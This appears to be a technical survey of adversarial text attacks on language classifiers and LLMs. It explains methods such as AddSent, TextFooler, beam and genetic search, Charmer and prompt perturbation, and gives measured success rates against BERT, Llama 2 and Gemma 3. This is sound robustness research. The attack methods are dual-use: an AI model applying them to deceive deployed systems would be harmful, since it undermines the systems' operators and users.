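In inference tasks, the model judges how one sentence relates to another, and researchers often use a fixed rule to choose which one to change. Iyyer and colleagues changed only the first sentence, for simplicity, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed only the hypothesis, the sentence whose truth the model judges from the other.

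### Placing an added sentence

An added sentence can go at the start of the text, between two sentences, or at the end, so a text of m sentences has m + 1 positions for it. The film review has one sentence, so "I saw it on a Tuesday." can go before or after it.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) always added their sentence at the end of the paragraph. They tested models on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia paragraphs. They call the choice of position somewhat arbitrary, but point out that a sentence in the middle could separate a word like "he" from the person it refers to, and that readers expect the first sentence of a paragraph to introduce its topic. An attacker also has to consider the model's input limit. BERT takes at most 512 tokens, so a sentence added at the end of a longer text may be cut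 off.

Their main attack, AddSent, writes a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it works like this:

1. Change key words in the question, using antonyms for nouns and adjectives and similar names or numbers for the rest. "ABC" becomes "NBC", and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
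3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the grammar separately, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

AddSent then tries each remaining version on the victim model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, adds a random approved sentence without querying the model.

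AddAny adds ten words that need not form a grammatical sentence. It starts with random common words and goes through the ten slots in random order, trying 20 other common words and all the words of the question in each. It doesn't need to rank the slots, because they hold no original words to preserve. The search can take thousands of queries per question. AddCommon works the same way but doesn't try the words of the question.

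The table gives average F1 scores for four versions of two models. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the right answer, and a perfect match scores 100.

| Text added at the end | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 |
| AddSent | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 |
| AddAny | 6.7 |

AddSent lowered the average F1 score of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. All of the models predate BERT, so the scores are out of date. When AddSent caused an error, the four main models took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

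Human scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent. Much of this drop occurs because the attack picks the worst result from up to five versions, and people make occasional mistakes on any of them. Under AddOneSent, human scores fell only to 89.2. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one model's errors by hand and found one added sentence that a reader could take as an answer.

Lei and colleagues object that inserted sentences change the meaning of the original text. Jia and Liang accept this change and require only that the added sentence doesn't contradict the right answer. Their attack, AddSent, therefore tests whether a model can distinguish a relevant sentence from one that only resembles the question, whereas a paraphrase attack tests whether a model reacts to a change that shouldn't matter.

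If an attack always uses the same position, a model may learn to ignore text there. Jia and Liang retrained one of the models on texts with added sentences, and its F1 score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Because they changed both at once, the test doesn't show how much of the drop was due to position.

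*Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes *AddSent-Diverse*, a later version of AddSent that generates more varied sentences so that models can't rely on such clues. A tester can vary the position of the added sentence for the same reason.

### Many positions or many rewrites

The table compares the levels for the 220-word review from the start of this section. The character figures assume an alphabet of 70, and the word figures assume the range of candidates in the earlier examples.

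| Edit | Positions | Candidates per position | Queries to rank the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | About 2,400 | About 70 | About 2,400 with Charmer's test |
| Word | 220 | 5 to 50 | 221 by deletion |
| Rewritten sentence | 11 | No fixed limit | 11 if scored alone |
| Added sentence | 12 | No fixed limit | 12 with one test sentence |

Characters are hard to rank mainly because a text has so many positions. Most single edits affect only a few of the model's tokens, so many positions may get similar scores, and a small error in the test can change their order. But once an attack has picked a position, it can try every letter of the alphabet there and be certain to find the best single edit at that position.

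Ranking sentence positions takes few queries, but the attacker learns much less from it about which changes will work. As with words, a high score doesn't mean a valid replacement will change the answer. If every paraphrase of a sentence fails, the sentence may be a poor target, or the paraphrasing program may not have produced the right version. The attacker can't tell which, because no test covers all the ways to rewrite a sentence. For added sentences, the best position can also depend on the wording, since a sentence that begins with "He" may fit in one gap and make no sense in another.

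## When to change: order, re-ranking and stopping

After ranking the positions in a text, an attacker must still decide which edit to make first, whether to re-rank the positions after each edit, and when to stop. TextFooler starts with the highest-ranked word, never re-ranks, and stops as soon as the model's answer changes. Other attacks make each of these decisions differently.

### How one edit changes the value of the next

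Suppose a classifier gives the review "A waste of time with feeble jokes" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the attacker has one candidate for each of three words. All the probabilities are invented.

| Edit | Probability if made alone | Drop | Probability if made after "misuse" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "misuse" for "waste" | 0.66 | 0.24 | – | – |
| "hours" for "time" | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
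| "weak" for "feeble" | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

"Waste of time" is a stock phrase, so once "waste" is gone, replacing "time" has almost no further effect. "Feeble" becomes a better target because it is now the clearest sign of a negative review.

An attack that keeps its first ranking replaces "waste", "time" and "feeble" in that order, and the probability falls to 0.66, 0.63 and then 0.43. An attack that re-ranks after the first edit replaces "feeble" right after "waste" and reaches 0.46 with two edits. Both use six queries here, but re-ranking takes far more queries in a long text because each round tests every remaining word.

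Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, describe the same problem: replacing the three top-ranked words may fail when replacing only the first and third would succeed. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, measured a case on BERT. One substitution raised the probability of the wrong answer by 2.92 millionths on its own, and by 4.77 millionths, or 63% more, after another word had been replaced with "cinema". Both amounts are tiny because the model was almost certain of its answer. In all but one of 300 news articles and film reviews, they found edits that became more effective after other edits.

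### Five ways to search

As before, W is the number of words and T the number of candidates for each.

*Fixed ranking* scores every word once and works down the list. At each word, it tries all T candidates and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the right answer. Scoring the words by masking takes W queries, and trying the candidates takes T more for each word the attack reaches.

*Full greedy search* has no separate ranking. In every round, it tries all the candidates at all the unchanged words and makes the single best edit, so it re-ranks after each one. The first round takes W × T queries and the second (W − 1) × T. For k edits, the total is

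T × [kW − k(k − 1)/2]

*Beam search* works the same way but carries the b best texts into the next round instead of one, because an edit that ranked second or third in the first round can turn out to be the better starting point.

*Genetic search* keeps a population of p changed texts over g generations. To make a new text, it picks two existing ones, favouring those closest to fooling the model, and mixes their words. It then replaces a random word in the result with the best substitute. The best text of each generation passes to the next unchanged.

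*Particle swarm search* also keeps a population of texts. For each text, it tests all possible single replacements and samples one of them. It then mixes the result with the best version of that text so far and the best text that any member of the population has reached.

The table gives the growth rates from Yoo and colleagues, along with worked figures. These figures assume five candidates per word and exclude the query on the original text. The first three rows also assume that three edits are enough. The last two are upper limits for 60 texts and 20 generations, the settings Yoo and colleagues used in their tests.

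| Search | Queries grow with | 20 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking (masking) | W × T | 35 | 215 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | 285 | 2,985 |
| Beam of eight | b × W² × T | 1,580 | 16,880 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | Up to 6,000 | Up to 6,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | Up to 120,000 | Up to 1,200,000 |

The cost of genetic search doesn't depend on the length of the text, because it changes one random word per new text.

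### The searches compared on the same texts

New attacks often change the search method and loosen the constraints at once, so a higher success rate may be due to either. Yoo and colleagues therefore held the candidates and constraints fixed and changed only the search. They attacked BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, 500 short film reviews (MR) and 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset, and an LSTM on the two sets of reviews only. They used three sources of candidates for each model and dataset, which makes 15 tests.

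Every search could change each word at most once and could not change stop words. Replacements had to keep the part of speech and score at least 0.9 on the similarity measures used for their source of candidates. There was no limit on queries. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Victim and texts | Candidates | Random order | Masking order | Full greedy | Beam of eight | Genetic | Particle swarm |
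|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | Embeddings | 29.9 | 33.2 | 39.5 | 42.7 | 37.6 | 47.2 |
| | HowNet | 72.3 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 89.3 | 96.6 |
| | WordNet | 53.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 74.9 |
| BERT, MR | Embeddings | 17.6 | 17.8 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| | HowNet | 48.8 | 53.6 | 78.6 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| | WordNet | 53.4 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.4 |
| BERT, SNLI | Embeddings | 18.3 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.1 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
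| | HowNet | 82.6 | 85.1 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| | WordNet | 46.2 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 51.9 |
| LSTM, Yelp | Embeddings | 47.4 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 51.3 | 54.9 |
| | HowNet | 88.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| | WordNet | 74.6 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| LSTM, MR | Embeddings | 34.4 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| | HowNet | 68.0 | 81.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
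| | WordNet | 71.8 | 72.0 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.6 |

The choice of candidates matters much more than the choice of search. For BERT on Yelp, switching the candidates from embeddings to HowNet raises the success of the masking order by 59 points. Replacing the masking order with another search adds at most 29 points in any test, and that gain is for BERT on MR with HowNet candidates.

The masking order beat a random order in all 15 comparisons, but the median gap was only 1.9 points. The largest gap was 20 points, for BERT on Yelp with HowNet candidates.

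A poor ranking can work worse than a random order. For BERT on SNLI with HowNet candidates, the attack succeeded on 68.4% of the pairs when it ordered words by gradient norm, and on 82.6% when it ordered them randomly. Yoo and colleagues don't explain this result. Perhaps the words with the largest gradients had weak candidates, and replacing them first used up the change that the similarity constraint allowed.

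The next table compares the searches when they attack BERT using HowNet candidates. Each cell gives the average number of queries for a successful attack, then the share of words changed. The shares cover only texts that every search attacked successfully, so they are comparable.

| Search | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 279, 7.46% | 49, 9.93% | 30, 6.19% |
| Masking order | 344, 4.73% | 58, 7.77% | 47, 5.65% |
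| Full greedy | 3,668, 2.52% | 214, 6.14% | 77, 5.02% |
| Beam of eight | 19,810, 2.42% | 632, 6.10% | 125, 5.02% |
| Genetic | 11,015, 4.21% | 1,670, 6.41% | 477, 5.14% |
| Particle swarm | 62,346, 6.08% | 2,039, 6.46% | 398, 5.14% |

On Yelp, the beam search of width eight used 58 times as many queries as the masking order and gained 3.3 points. It also halved the share of words changed, and perplexity, one measure of how well the texts read, rose by 21.4% rather than 42.3%. Full greedy search gets nearly all of this benefit with less than a fifth of the beam's queries.

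On Yelp, particle swarm search had the highest success rate but changed more words than the masking order. On the short texts, its success rate was never more than 1.2 points above that of beam search. Genetic search had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of the 15 tests and used more queries in 11 of them.

Full greedy search differs from the masking order in two ways, because it re-ranks the words and judges each one by its actual replacements. PWWS also judges words largely by their replacements but ranks them only once, so comparing it with full greedy search better isolates the effect of re-ranking. Averaged over the 15 tests, full greedy search's success rate was 4.9 points higher than the masking order's but only 1.5 points higher than PWWS's. Most of the gain in success therefore seems to come from trying the replacements. Re-ranking did more to reduce the number of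 edits. In attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews and WordNet candidates, PWWS changed 6.10% of the words and full greedy search changed 4.76%.

The best search also depends on the number of queries available. With few queries, fixed rankings beat full greedy and beam search on both sets of reviews, but they fell behind as the limit rose. At the smallest limits, random and gradient orders did better than masking, which uses W queries before making its first edit.

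On SNLI, ranking the words first often used more queries than it saved. With embedding candidates, full greedy search averaged 7 queries and was slightly more successful than the masking order, which averaged 22. So few replacements passed the constraints that trying them all took fewer queries than masking every word. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and a fixed ranking for longer texts or when time is short.

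Berger, Riezler and colleagues (*Don't Search for a Search Method*, 2021) question whether such tests can separate good searches from bad ones. Under the usual constraints, their more elaborate optimisation method did not improve on TextAttack's benchmark results. Simple rules that picked nearest neighbours without querying the victim still had substantial success, with a tenth of the queries or fewer. They conclude that the tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict. The small differences in the embedding rows fit this criticism, since a search can't do much with a handful of permitted texts. The HowNet rows fit it less well, at least for the short film reviews, where success ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%.

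### Cheaper re-ranking and reversible edits

Full greedy search takes many queries because it tests every remaining candidate again in every round. Yang and colleagues test all the candidates once, keep the best one for each word, and then re-rank only those. For W words with T candidates each, the first round takes W × T queries and each later round takes fewer than W. With 200 words, five candidates each and three edits, that is 1,397 queries instead of 2,985. The weakness is that the best candidate for a word may change once other words have changed.

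They compared this search with PWWS, using the same WordNet synonyms and a limit of 20 replacements. Against a convolutional network on long film reviews, success rose from 90.56% to 95.58% and the average number of replacements fell from 5.87 to 4.5. On news, success rose from 81.98% to 85.76% and replacements fell from 6.03 to 4.8. The benefit was small on questions from Yahoo Answers, where one network's success rate rose by only 0.6 points. Those questions average 32 words, and PWWS already needed only about three replacements, so there was little to gain from a better order.

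Except for the two population-based ones, these searches never undo an edit. Liu and colleagues remove this limitation with a local search. In each round, it considers changing another word, restoring a changed word to the original, or switching a replacement for a different one. It makes whichever move helps most and stops when the attack succeeds or no move helps. In the invented review, it could restore "time" if replacing that word had turned out to be useless.

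They put this search into five existing attacks without changing the candidates or constraints. It had the higher success rate in 25 of 26 comparisons. Against BERT on short film reviews, TextFooler's fixed ranking succeeded on 78.59% of texts with 128 queries, and the local search succeeded on 92.94% with 614. On another set of film reviews, it had about the same success rate as particle swarm search (89.57% and 89.40%) but used 344 queries instead of 1,642. In question answering, it raised the success rate against BERT from 18.27% to 24.99% and the number of queries from 32 to 49.

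Part of the advantage over fixed rankings comes from re-ranking rather than reversing edits. But Liu and colleagues tested a version that could only add edits, which is ordinary greedy search, and its success rate was consistently lower.

### When to stop

Besides stopping at the first success, an attack can stop when it reaches a limit on edits or queries.

An edit limit lowers the average number of changes per text, partly because the most heavily changed texts are counted as failures. Yang and colleagues ran PWWS on the long film reviews with and without their limit of 20 replacements. The limit lowered the attack's success rate from 94.60% to 90.56% and the average number of replacements from 8.6 to 5.9. Liu and colleagues instead counted any text with more than 25% of its words changed as a failure. Two papers can therefore report different success rates for the same search because they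 set different limits.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows a larger share of words to be changed while many queries remain and tightens this cap as they run out. With a fixed cap of 10%, success against an LSTM fell from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 47.2% on short film reviews. The attack also starts by hiding random words, and abandons the text if the model's answer almost never changes.

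An attack can also continue after it has succeeded. The version of BeamAttack described earlier collects several successful texts, usually ten, and returns the one closest in meaning to the original according to an automatic measure. Human judges still rejected most of the texts they saw, so choosing from ten candidates doesn't guarantee a good text.

TAMPERS continues by restoring words. After its greedy stage has fooled the model with K changed words, it works as follows:

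1. Put back the original of the changed word with the lowest importance score.
2. Run a small genetic search over the candidates for the remaining K − 1 words, with ten texts and up to 100 generations.
3. If some combination still fools the model, keep it and restore the next word.
4. If none does, stop and return the last text that worked.

On long film reviews averaging 225 words, Zhao and colleagues report that TAMPERS changed 2.3% of the words when attacking BERT, or about five per review. PWWS changed 5.1% and TextFooler 8.7%, though they also used different candidate replacements. TAMPERS's search took 98 seconds per review, compared with 1,495 for particle swarm search and 2,477 for a genetic search over the whole text. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that TAMPERS needs many queries because its genetic search restarts after every restored word.

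Order also matters when restoring words. In the invented review, a fixed ranking ended with three edits. TAMPERS would first restore "feeble", which had the smallest drop on its own. The probability would go back up to 0.63 and, with no other candidates to try, the attack would stop with all three edits in place. Restoring "time" instead would have left the probability at 0.46, and the attack would still have succeeded. Testing each changed word separately would have found this in at most three queries.

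### Any valid change or the smallest one

An attack that stops at its first success has found a change that works, which is enough to measure a success rate. To find the smallest change, the attacker must also rule out every smaller one. Full greedy search is guaranteed to do this only if it succeeds within two edits. Its first round tests every permitted single edit, so if it succeeds with two, no single edit would have worked. If it needs three, it has tested only the pairs that include its first edit, and another pair might have been enough. Ruling that out would require testing all the remaining pairs, and a 200-word text with five candidates per word has 497,500 pairs in total.

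The number of edits in a successful text is therefore an upper limit on how many the model's answer can withstand. A tester who wants to know how fragile an answer is should use beam search or undo unneeded edits, while one who only needs many changed texts for training can stop at the first success.

The distinction matters most when the attacker sees only the predicted label, because without probabilities no edit shows progress until the label changes. Many label-only attacks therefore begin with a large change, which succeeds almost at once, and use their remaining queries to shrink it. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces many words at random until the model is wrong. It then uses a local search to reduce the change, learning which words matter from how the label responds.

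The shrinking can waste queries. *HQA-Attack* (2024) criticises the first attack of this kind for using many queries to maintain a large set of candidate texts in every round. *LimeAttack* (2023) argues that a poor starting text limits both the success rate and the quality of the result, so it starts from the original text instead. Guo and colleagues found that the share of words changed by their label-only attack kept falling as they raised the query limit, on both short and long reviews.

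### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Yoo and colleagues' full comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The 2025 BeamAttack study attacked older models (a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa). Its beam search fooled BERT on 98% of propaganda texts, compared with 70% for BERT-Attack, which uses a fixed ranking. But BeamAttack could also delete words, so the search isn't the only difference between the two attacks.

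Liang and colleagues provide the closest evidence, with a limit of 100 queries per text and only labels visible. The victim models include Gemma 3, released in 2025, and a small version of Qwen2.5 from 2024. The attack searches for a group of words that keeps the label the same even when the rest of the text changes. To test a group, it keeps those words fixed, changes the others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. It adds one word at a time until the label almost always stays the same, then replaces the words in the group. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the best single word was "great", but the group had to include "character" as well.

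LimeAttack scores each word separately. The table compares the success rates of the two attacks in per cent, with PivotAttack first.

| Victim | Yelp | MR | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7, 7.2 | 47.5, 40.1 | 15.5, 13.4 |
| Gemma 3, not fine-tuned | 39.8, 38.6 | 62.2, 51.2 | 34.9, 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5, not fine-tuned | 16.1, 13.5 | 44.1, 43.1 | 21.8, 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9, 3.7 | 32.1, 30.0 | 6.5, 6.0 |

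Choosing words as a group usually helped, but mostly by less than three points, and LimeAttack did better against Qwen2.5 on Amazon reviews. The two attacks also differ in other ways. Liang and colleagues ran a more direct test on the LSTM by replacing the chosen group with a random one, and success fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on the short film reviews.

Fine-tuning the victim model made a larger difference than changing the search. On Yelp, the eight attacks in the study succeeded on 12.5% to 16.1% of texts against Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning, and on 2.9% to 3.9% with it. None of the attacks could search very far with only 100 queries for a long review. Beam search's advantage over a fixed ranking took thousands of queries to appear on BERT, so these results can't show whether it also holds for newer models.

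## Character, subword and sentence edits compared

Yoo and colleagues could compare searches fairly because they kept the candidates and constraints the same. A comparison between edit levels can't do this. Moving from words to characters changes the candidates by definition, and it usually changes the constraints too, since a part-of-speech check makes little sense for a typo. A study can still use the same victim model and texts, give every attack a similar amount of searching, set equally strict constraints and measure all changes in the same way. If any of these differ, a difference in results between two attacks may have little to do with the level at which they edit.

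Four studies test the same models with edits at more than one level. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer, their character attack, with nine others. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, changed the instructions people give to language models. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, built a set of robustness tests for classifiers. *How Perturbations Propagate* applied mostly random edits to small language models. The table shows what each study kept equal.

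| Study | Victim and texts | Constraints | Search effort | Measure of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | Same | Each attack's own defaults | Differs, from 0.2 to 240 seconds per film review | Edit distance and embedding similarity for all |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same, but GPT-4 received prompts made for ChatGPT | Differ by attack | Word attacks search, sentence edits come from short lists | No common measure, but a human check of the prompts |
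| Chen and colleagues | Same | A cap on the degree of change | At least 100 versions of each text | A different one for each level |
| *How Perturbations Propagate* | Same | None | None in the main tests | Rate of edits, per character, token or word |

### Charmer and the word attacks on BERT

Charmer ranks the character positions, tries every letter at the best ones and repeats this after each edit. The fast version keeps only one position at each step. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed Charmer 10 edits per text, or 20 on news articles, and ran the other attacks with their default settings. The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2, which contains short movie reviews.

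| Attack | Level | Success rate | Edit distance | Embedding similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Character | 100% | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Charmer, fast version | Character | 100% | 1.74 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| TextBugger | Mostly character | 68.49% | 5.97 | 0.91 | 1.75 |
| TextFooler | Word | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
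| BERT-Attack | Word | 69.57% | 12.19 | 0.87 | 239.80 |
| TextGrad | Word or subword | 94.04% | 21.61 | 0.75 | 19.94 |

Charmer's higher success rate doesn't show that character attacks beat word attacks in general. DeepWordBug also edits characters, and its success rate is 18.6 points below Charmer's, while the word attack TextFooler is only 4.8 points below. Charmer's embedding similarity is also slightly closer to TextFooler's than to DeepWordBug's. The two character attacks resemble each other only in edit distance, which usually rates typos as smaller changes than synonyms.

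The gap between Charmer and DeepWordBug probably comes from the search, since DeepWordBug picks its typos at random.

The next table separates Charmer from the other character attacks. It gives the highest success rate against BERT in each group, in per cent.

| Texts | Best word or subword attack | Best character attack other than Charmer | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.16 | 90.94 | 100 |
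| AG News | 85.85 | 90.02 | 98.51 |
| MNLI (inference) | 97.97 | 85.36 | 100 |
| QNLI (inference) | 80.64 | 75.77 | 97.68 |
| RTE (inference) | 81.77 | 74.13 | 97.01 |

Without Charmer, a word or subword attack does best on four of the five datasets. The same is true for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. The case for character attacks in this study therefore rests on Charmer, a single well-designed attack. An equally thorough search might help word attacks close some of the gap, since full greedy and beam searches raised their success in tests by Yoo and colleagues.

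Longer search time doesn't explain Charmer's lead over TextFooler on the film reviews, because Charmer's fast version took less than half as long as TextFooler. Greater access to the model doesn't explain it either, since Charmer needs no gradients.

The constraints are a bigger problem for the comparison. TextFooler has to keep each replaced word's part of speech and stay close to the original meaning, whereas Charmer only has to stay within its edit limit. Charmer's 100% includes every text within that limit that fools the model, even if an edit turns "film" into "firm" or removes a word that a reader needs. TextFooler's limits also let many invalid texts through. The table therefore can't show which level of edit would succeed most often if only valid texts counted.

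### The same attacks on Llama 2

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 (2023). They placed each text between two pieces of instruction and compared the probabilities the model gave to the class names as its next token. They used only the fast version of Charmer. Each cell gives the success rate and the average edit distance.

| Attack | Level | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE |
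|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, fast version | Character | 95.47%, 2.55 | 93.51%, 2.40 | 97.10%, 1.68 |
| DeepWordBug | Character | 50.82%, 5.24 | 49.93%, 3.86 | 50.97%, 2.67 |
| TextBugger | Mostly character | 41.89%, 8.99 | 58.92%, 10.59 | 79.61%, 7.76 |
| TextFooler | Word | 85.79%, 20.91 | 64.04%, 18.03 | 86.41%, 8.92 |
| BERT-Attack | Word | 57.86%, 12.05 | 60.30%, 14.07 | 90.78%, 8.77 |
| BAE | Word | 60.13%, 10.55 | 47.16%, 10.36 | 66.02%, 6.96 |

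On the film reviews, DeepWordBug's success rate is 31 points lower against Llama 2 than against BERT, TextFooler's is 9 points lower, and the fast version of Charmer's is less than 5 points lower. This fits the evidence that larger models can often reconstruct a misspelled word. A model has a good chance of recovering from a random misspelling, but Charmer keeps searching for one that the model can't recover from. However, BERT had been fine-tuned on the task and Llama 2 was following a prompt, so model size isn't the only difference.

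Leaving out Charmer again puts word attacks ahead on all three datasets, by 35 points on SST-2, 5 on QNLI and 11 on RTE.

The study also tested the changed texts on models other than the one attacked. The success rate fell considerably for both Charmer and TextFooler, with no clear difference between them. A tester therefore can't assume that typos found on one model will transfer to another better than synonyms do.

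### Sentence edits in instructions

Charmer's tables contain no sentence attacks. Zhu and colleagues included them, but changed a different part of the input. When someone asks a language model to classify a review, the input consists of an instruction, P, and the review, x. Most attacks in the earlier sections change x, while this study changed P and left every review as it was. It looked for a change δ that does the most damage across the whole dataset:

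max Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y)

where L is the model's error and the sum runs over all texts x with their right answers y. The measure of damage is the performance drop rate:

PDR = 1 − (performance with the changed prompt) / (performance with the original prompt)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the rate is 25%. The table gives averages over prompts and models for all 13 datasets in the study and for three relevant tasks: sentiment (SST-2), inference (MNLI) and question answering (SQuAD).

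| Level | Attack | All datasets | SST-2 | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | 21% | 25% | 32% | 9% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | 17% | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| Word | TextFooler | 31% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| Word | BERT-Attack | 33% | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| Sentence, added text | CheckList | 12% | 22% | 14% | 2% |
| Sentence, added text | StressTest | 11% | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Sentence, rewording | Prompts translated from other languages | 22% | 28% | 22% | 8% |

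The introduction to *PromptRobust* gives 39% for word attacks, but the results support a figure of 31% to 33%.

Word edits did the most damage and added text did the least, but the two kinds of attack weren't compared on equal terms. Producing an attacked prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average, as the attack tested one change after another. Of the attacks that add text, StressTest had only three fixed additions to choose from, such as "and true is true", and CheckList had 50 random strings of ten letters and digits.

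The text that CheckList and StressTest add is also unrelated to the task. AddSent's sentences, which resembled the question, did far more damage, although to much older models. So the low scores for CheckList and StressTest don't show that sentence edits are weak in general.

The reworded prompts come closer to a paraphrase attack. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each dataset in each of six languages, including Chinese, French and Arabic, and translated them into English. They call these "semantic-level" edits and list them separately from sentence edits. The prompts did about as much damage as the character attacks, even though nobody searched for harmful wording phrase by phrase.

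The model mattered more than the level of the edit. Averaged over all the attacks, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, but by only 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure probably overstates its robustness, because its prompts had been tuned to attack ChatGPT, and the study found that attacked prompts transfer poorly between models. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%. For every attack, the standard deviation was at least as large as the average drop, so many individual prompts don't follow the order in the table.

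*PromptBench* (2023), a library for evaluating language models, includes the same pairs of character, word and sentence attacks. Using it to compare levels also requires allowing for the same difference in search effort.

### Three levels on one classifier

Chen and colleagues changed the texts themselves and tested two sizes of RoBERTa on film reviews, news articles and online comments that may contain hate speech. The changes were typos, look-alike characters and misspellings that sound right; synonyms, words that fit the context and changed word endings; and new sentence structures and irrelevant additions. They took 1,000 texts from each dataset and made at least 100 versions of each one at every degree of change, which controls the search effort better than the other studies do.

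The degree of change has a different definition at each level. If N is the number of characters or words in the original and n is the number changed, the definitions are:

- for deliberate character edits, n / N counted in characters
- for word edits and everyday typos, n / N counted in words
- for sentence edits, 1 − cos(u, v), where u and v are the sentence embeddings of the two texts

Changing "film" to "films" in the film review has a degree of about 0.02 as a deliberate character edit (one change in 53 characters) and 0.10 as a word edit (one word in ten). At a degree of 0.10, an attack can either make five character edits, which could damage half the words, or replace one word. Degrees can therefore rank only changes made at the same level.

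Character, subword and sentence edits also differ in how many texts stay valid. At a degree of 0.1, annotators accepted 94% of successful texts with deliberate typos, 32% of those with synonyms and 28% of those with new sentence structures. So when RoBERTa fails on a restructured sentence, the new sentence may deserve a different label.

Chen and colleagues respond by giving more weight to small changes. If θ_t is the model's score at the t-th degree, counting from the largest change to the smallest, the running score is

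V_t = 0.5 × V_{t−1} + 0.5 × θ_t

so the last and smallest degree contributes half of the final score. This reduces the influence of invalid texts within a level, but doesn't make a degree of 0.05 mean the same at two levels.

RoBERTa's results for deliberate typos show how much the scoring method matters. In the table, "average" is the share of changed versions that the smaller model classified correctly, and "worst" is the share of reviews for which it classified every version correctly. Its accuracy on unchanged film reviews was 95.3%.

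| Characters changed | Random words: average | Random words: worst | Important words: average | Important words: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 73.5% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 18.8% |

With 5% of characters changed at random, the model got 90.1% of the versions right, but nearly two thirds of the reviews had at least one version it got wrong. How robust it looks therefore depends on the column. A comparison that used average noise for one level of edit and a searched attack for another could show a 55-point gap because of the scoring alone.

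In the study, typos in important words, identified by masking, did more harm on average than random typos. But random typos produced a harmful version of more reviews. Chen and colleagues suggest that the targeted attack explores fewer possibilities because it keeps changing the same few words.

The smaller model often failed on new sentence structures and on deliberate character edits. Models that resisted changed word endings didn't always resist typos. The larger RoBERTa was more robust in every test, which may be partly because it was more accurate on ordinary text.

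### Random edits in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Unlike the other studies, *How Perturbations Propagate* tests subword edits separately from word edits. It used a program to change a given share of the characters, tokens or words in 300 Wikipedia passages and measured the effects. The models continue a text rather than classify it, so the study uses two other measures instead of a success rate.

Output divergence is the edit distance between the continuations that a model generates after the original and the changed passage, divided by the length of the longer continuation. Negative log-likelihood is the logarithm of perplexity, so it rises as the text becomes harder to predict. The table shows both for GPT-2 at edit rates of 5% and 30%. The unchanged passages had a negative log-likelihood of 3.92.

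| Edit | Divergence, 5% | Divergence, 30% | Log-likelihood measure, 5% | Log-likelihood measure, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Neighbouring-key typos | 0.514 | 0.796 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
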